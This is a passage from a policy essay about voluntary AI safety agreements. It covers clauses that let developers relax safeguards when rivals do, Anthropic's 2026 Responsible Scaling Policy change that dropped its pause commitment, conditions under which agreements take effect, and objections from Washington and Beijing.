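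A hypothetical safety score shows why the details matter. Suppose company A scores 80, company B scores 70, and an outsider releases a dangerous model that scores 40. If both companies follow OpenAI's conditions honestly, the outsider's release lets either drop to just above 40 but no further, and neither can cite the other's drop to go lower. Without the requirement to stay more protective than their rivals, B could drop to 35 to save money, and A could then cite B to lower its own score. Even OpenAI's version depends on each company measuring the others' safety correctly, and a company losing customers to a rival has a reason to underrate that rival's safeguards.

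The argument that a company may relax its safeguards because developers outside the agreement lack them works best for misuse. If a model that helps people build weapons is already free to download, strict filters on a second model with the same abilities add little protection. The argument fails for accidents, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make the company's own laboratory safer. A well-drafted clause would therefore let a company relax its filters against misuse but require it to keep the controls on its own agents.

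### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained the best-known promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

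An appendix sets out when rivals' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to act. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), two situations can require it to delay:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
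- **Its rivals are careful.** It has "strong evidence" that "all competitors" at this level can make such an argument themselves. It must then match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.

If one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't ahead and not all of its rivals are careful. Anthropic has made its obligation depend on its least careful rival, the "weakest link" in Barrett's terms.

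"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. It corresponds to either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress running at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This may not meet the second test, because Anthropic specified in July that the overall pace has to speed up, not just be faster than it would have been without AI.

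Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Outside reviewers comment on the company's risk reports, and roughly once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

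Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He concedes that the old policy gave people the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if its rivals did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In fact, a footnote in the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

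Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Here a change of policy, rather than a dangerous release, sets off the same chain of exceptions. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to.

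Anthropic's argument is sound for a long pause when a rival is close behind, and the model of delay supports the same conclusion. But the argument doesn't justify dropping every unconditional promise. A developer that is four months ahead could promise to wait up to four months whatever its rivals do, and the whole wait would count towards the delay. Anthropic's first situation comes close to this, but only for "highly capable" models. The company has also stated since April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and its postponement in November suggests that it sometimes will.

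### The case for small agreements

A small group can usually agree faster. Anthropic announced METR's terms of access 33 days after promising to admit embedded evaluators, while the Council of Europe spent almost two years negotiating its convention, which no state had ratified by October 2026. Small groups can also demand more. METR can publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes, whereas the six companies that signed the White House Accord don't have to publish anything their auditors find.

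An agreement among a few developers may also cover most of the risk from new capabilities, because few developers produce them. In Epoch's data for May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 156, while Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models, scored 151.6. An agreement among those three companies would have covered much of the new capability that spring, including any they were testing in private.

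Good practices can also spread beyond the group. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz thinks the effect is real but objects that Anthropic spreads its practices by racing, which encourages others to race. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example.

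Three willing developers should therefore start audits, incident reporting and research without waiting for the other seven. Three are enough for a long delay only if the fourth is far behind.

### Ways to bring outsiders in

The simplest remedy is open accession, which lets any developer join on published terms without the founders' consent. The Seoul commitments grew from 16 companies to 20 after the summit. Open accession takes almost no effort and addresses the complaint that safety agreements are exclusive, but it gives reluctant developers no new reason to join.

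A second remedy is for the duty to take effect only once enough developers have joined, so that none has to hold back alone. But "enough" is hard to define. Suppose developers A and B share the lead, C is 2 months behind, D is 4 months behind and E is 12 months behind. They are considering a 12-month delay that would not slow developers who stay out of the agreement at all.

| Who joins | Nearest outsider | What the delay counts for |
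|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 2 months |
| A, B and D | C | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D | 4 months |
| A, B, C and D | E | 12 months |

D's signature adds nothing to the delay unless C also signs, in which case it adds eight months. It would therefore be better to start the delay once every developer less than 12 months behind the leader has joined, rather than once any three have, with a body such as AISI measuring the gaps. But C and D can then each block the agreement, and may want something in return for signing.

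Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, finds that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce their agreements, but coordinate fairly easily. A good condition for when an agreement takes effect uses this ease of coordination, because a developer that would never wait alone may be glad to wait if it knows its closest rivals are waiting too.

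Governments can also give developers a financial incentive to join. A ministry could buy AI services only from signatories, or a country could require anyone who sells AI there to adopt the signatories' safeguards. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the chemicals it covered with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Restricting market access works well against a developer that sells subscriptions to banks, but much less well against one that gives its model away.

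A law applies to every developer in its territory, whether or not they agree to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that refused to sign its Code. Domestic law could settle most of the competition among the seven American developers, which may be the most urgent part because they are closest to one another. It would not remove *L*, but the nearest outsider would then be a foreign rival instead of an American one. Anthropic has begun work on this question and plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

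### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Neither government that could close the gap has shown much interest in a slowdown. President Trump rejected a draft order on testing in May because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A year earlier, when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Release clauses rest on the same concern that a rival might not stop.

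China has a different objection. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others from doing so. If the leaders in AI proposed a pause while American export controls remained in force, it would look very much like such an obstruction.

The two objections are hard to satisfy together. If the United States and China both stop for a year, China stays behind, but if only the United States stops, it loses its lead. Audits and incident reports avoid this problem because they largely don't affect which country is ahead. Each government could also require them of its own developers without first settling that question.
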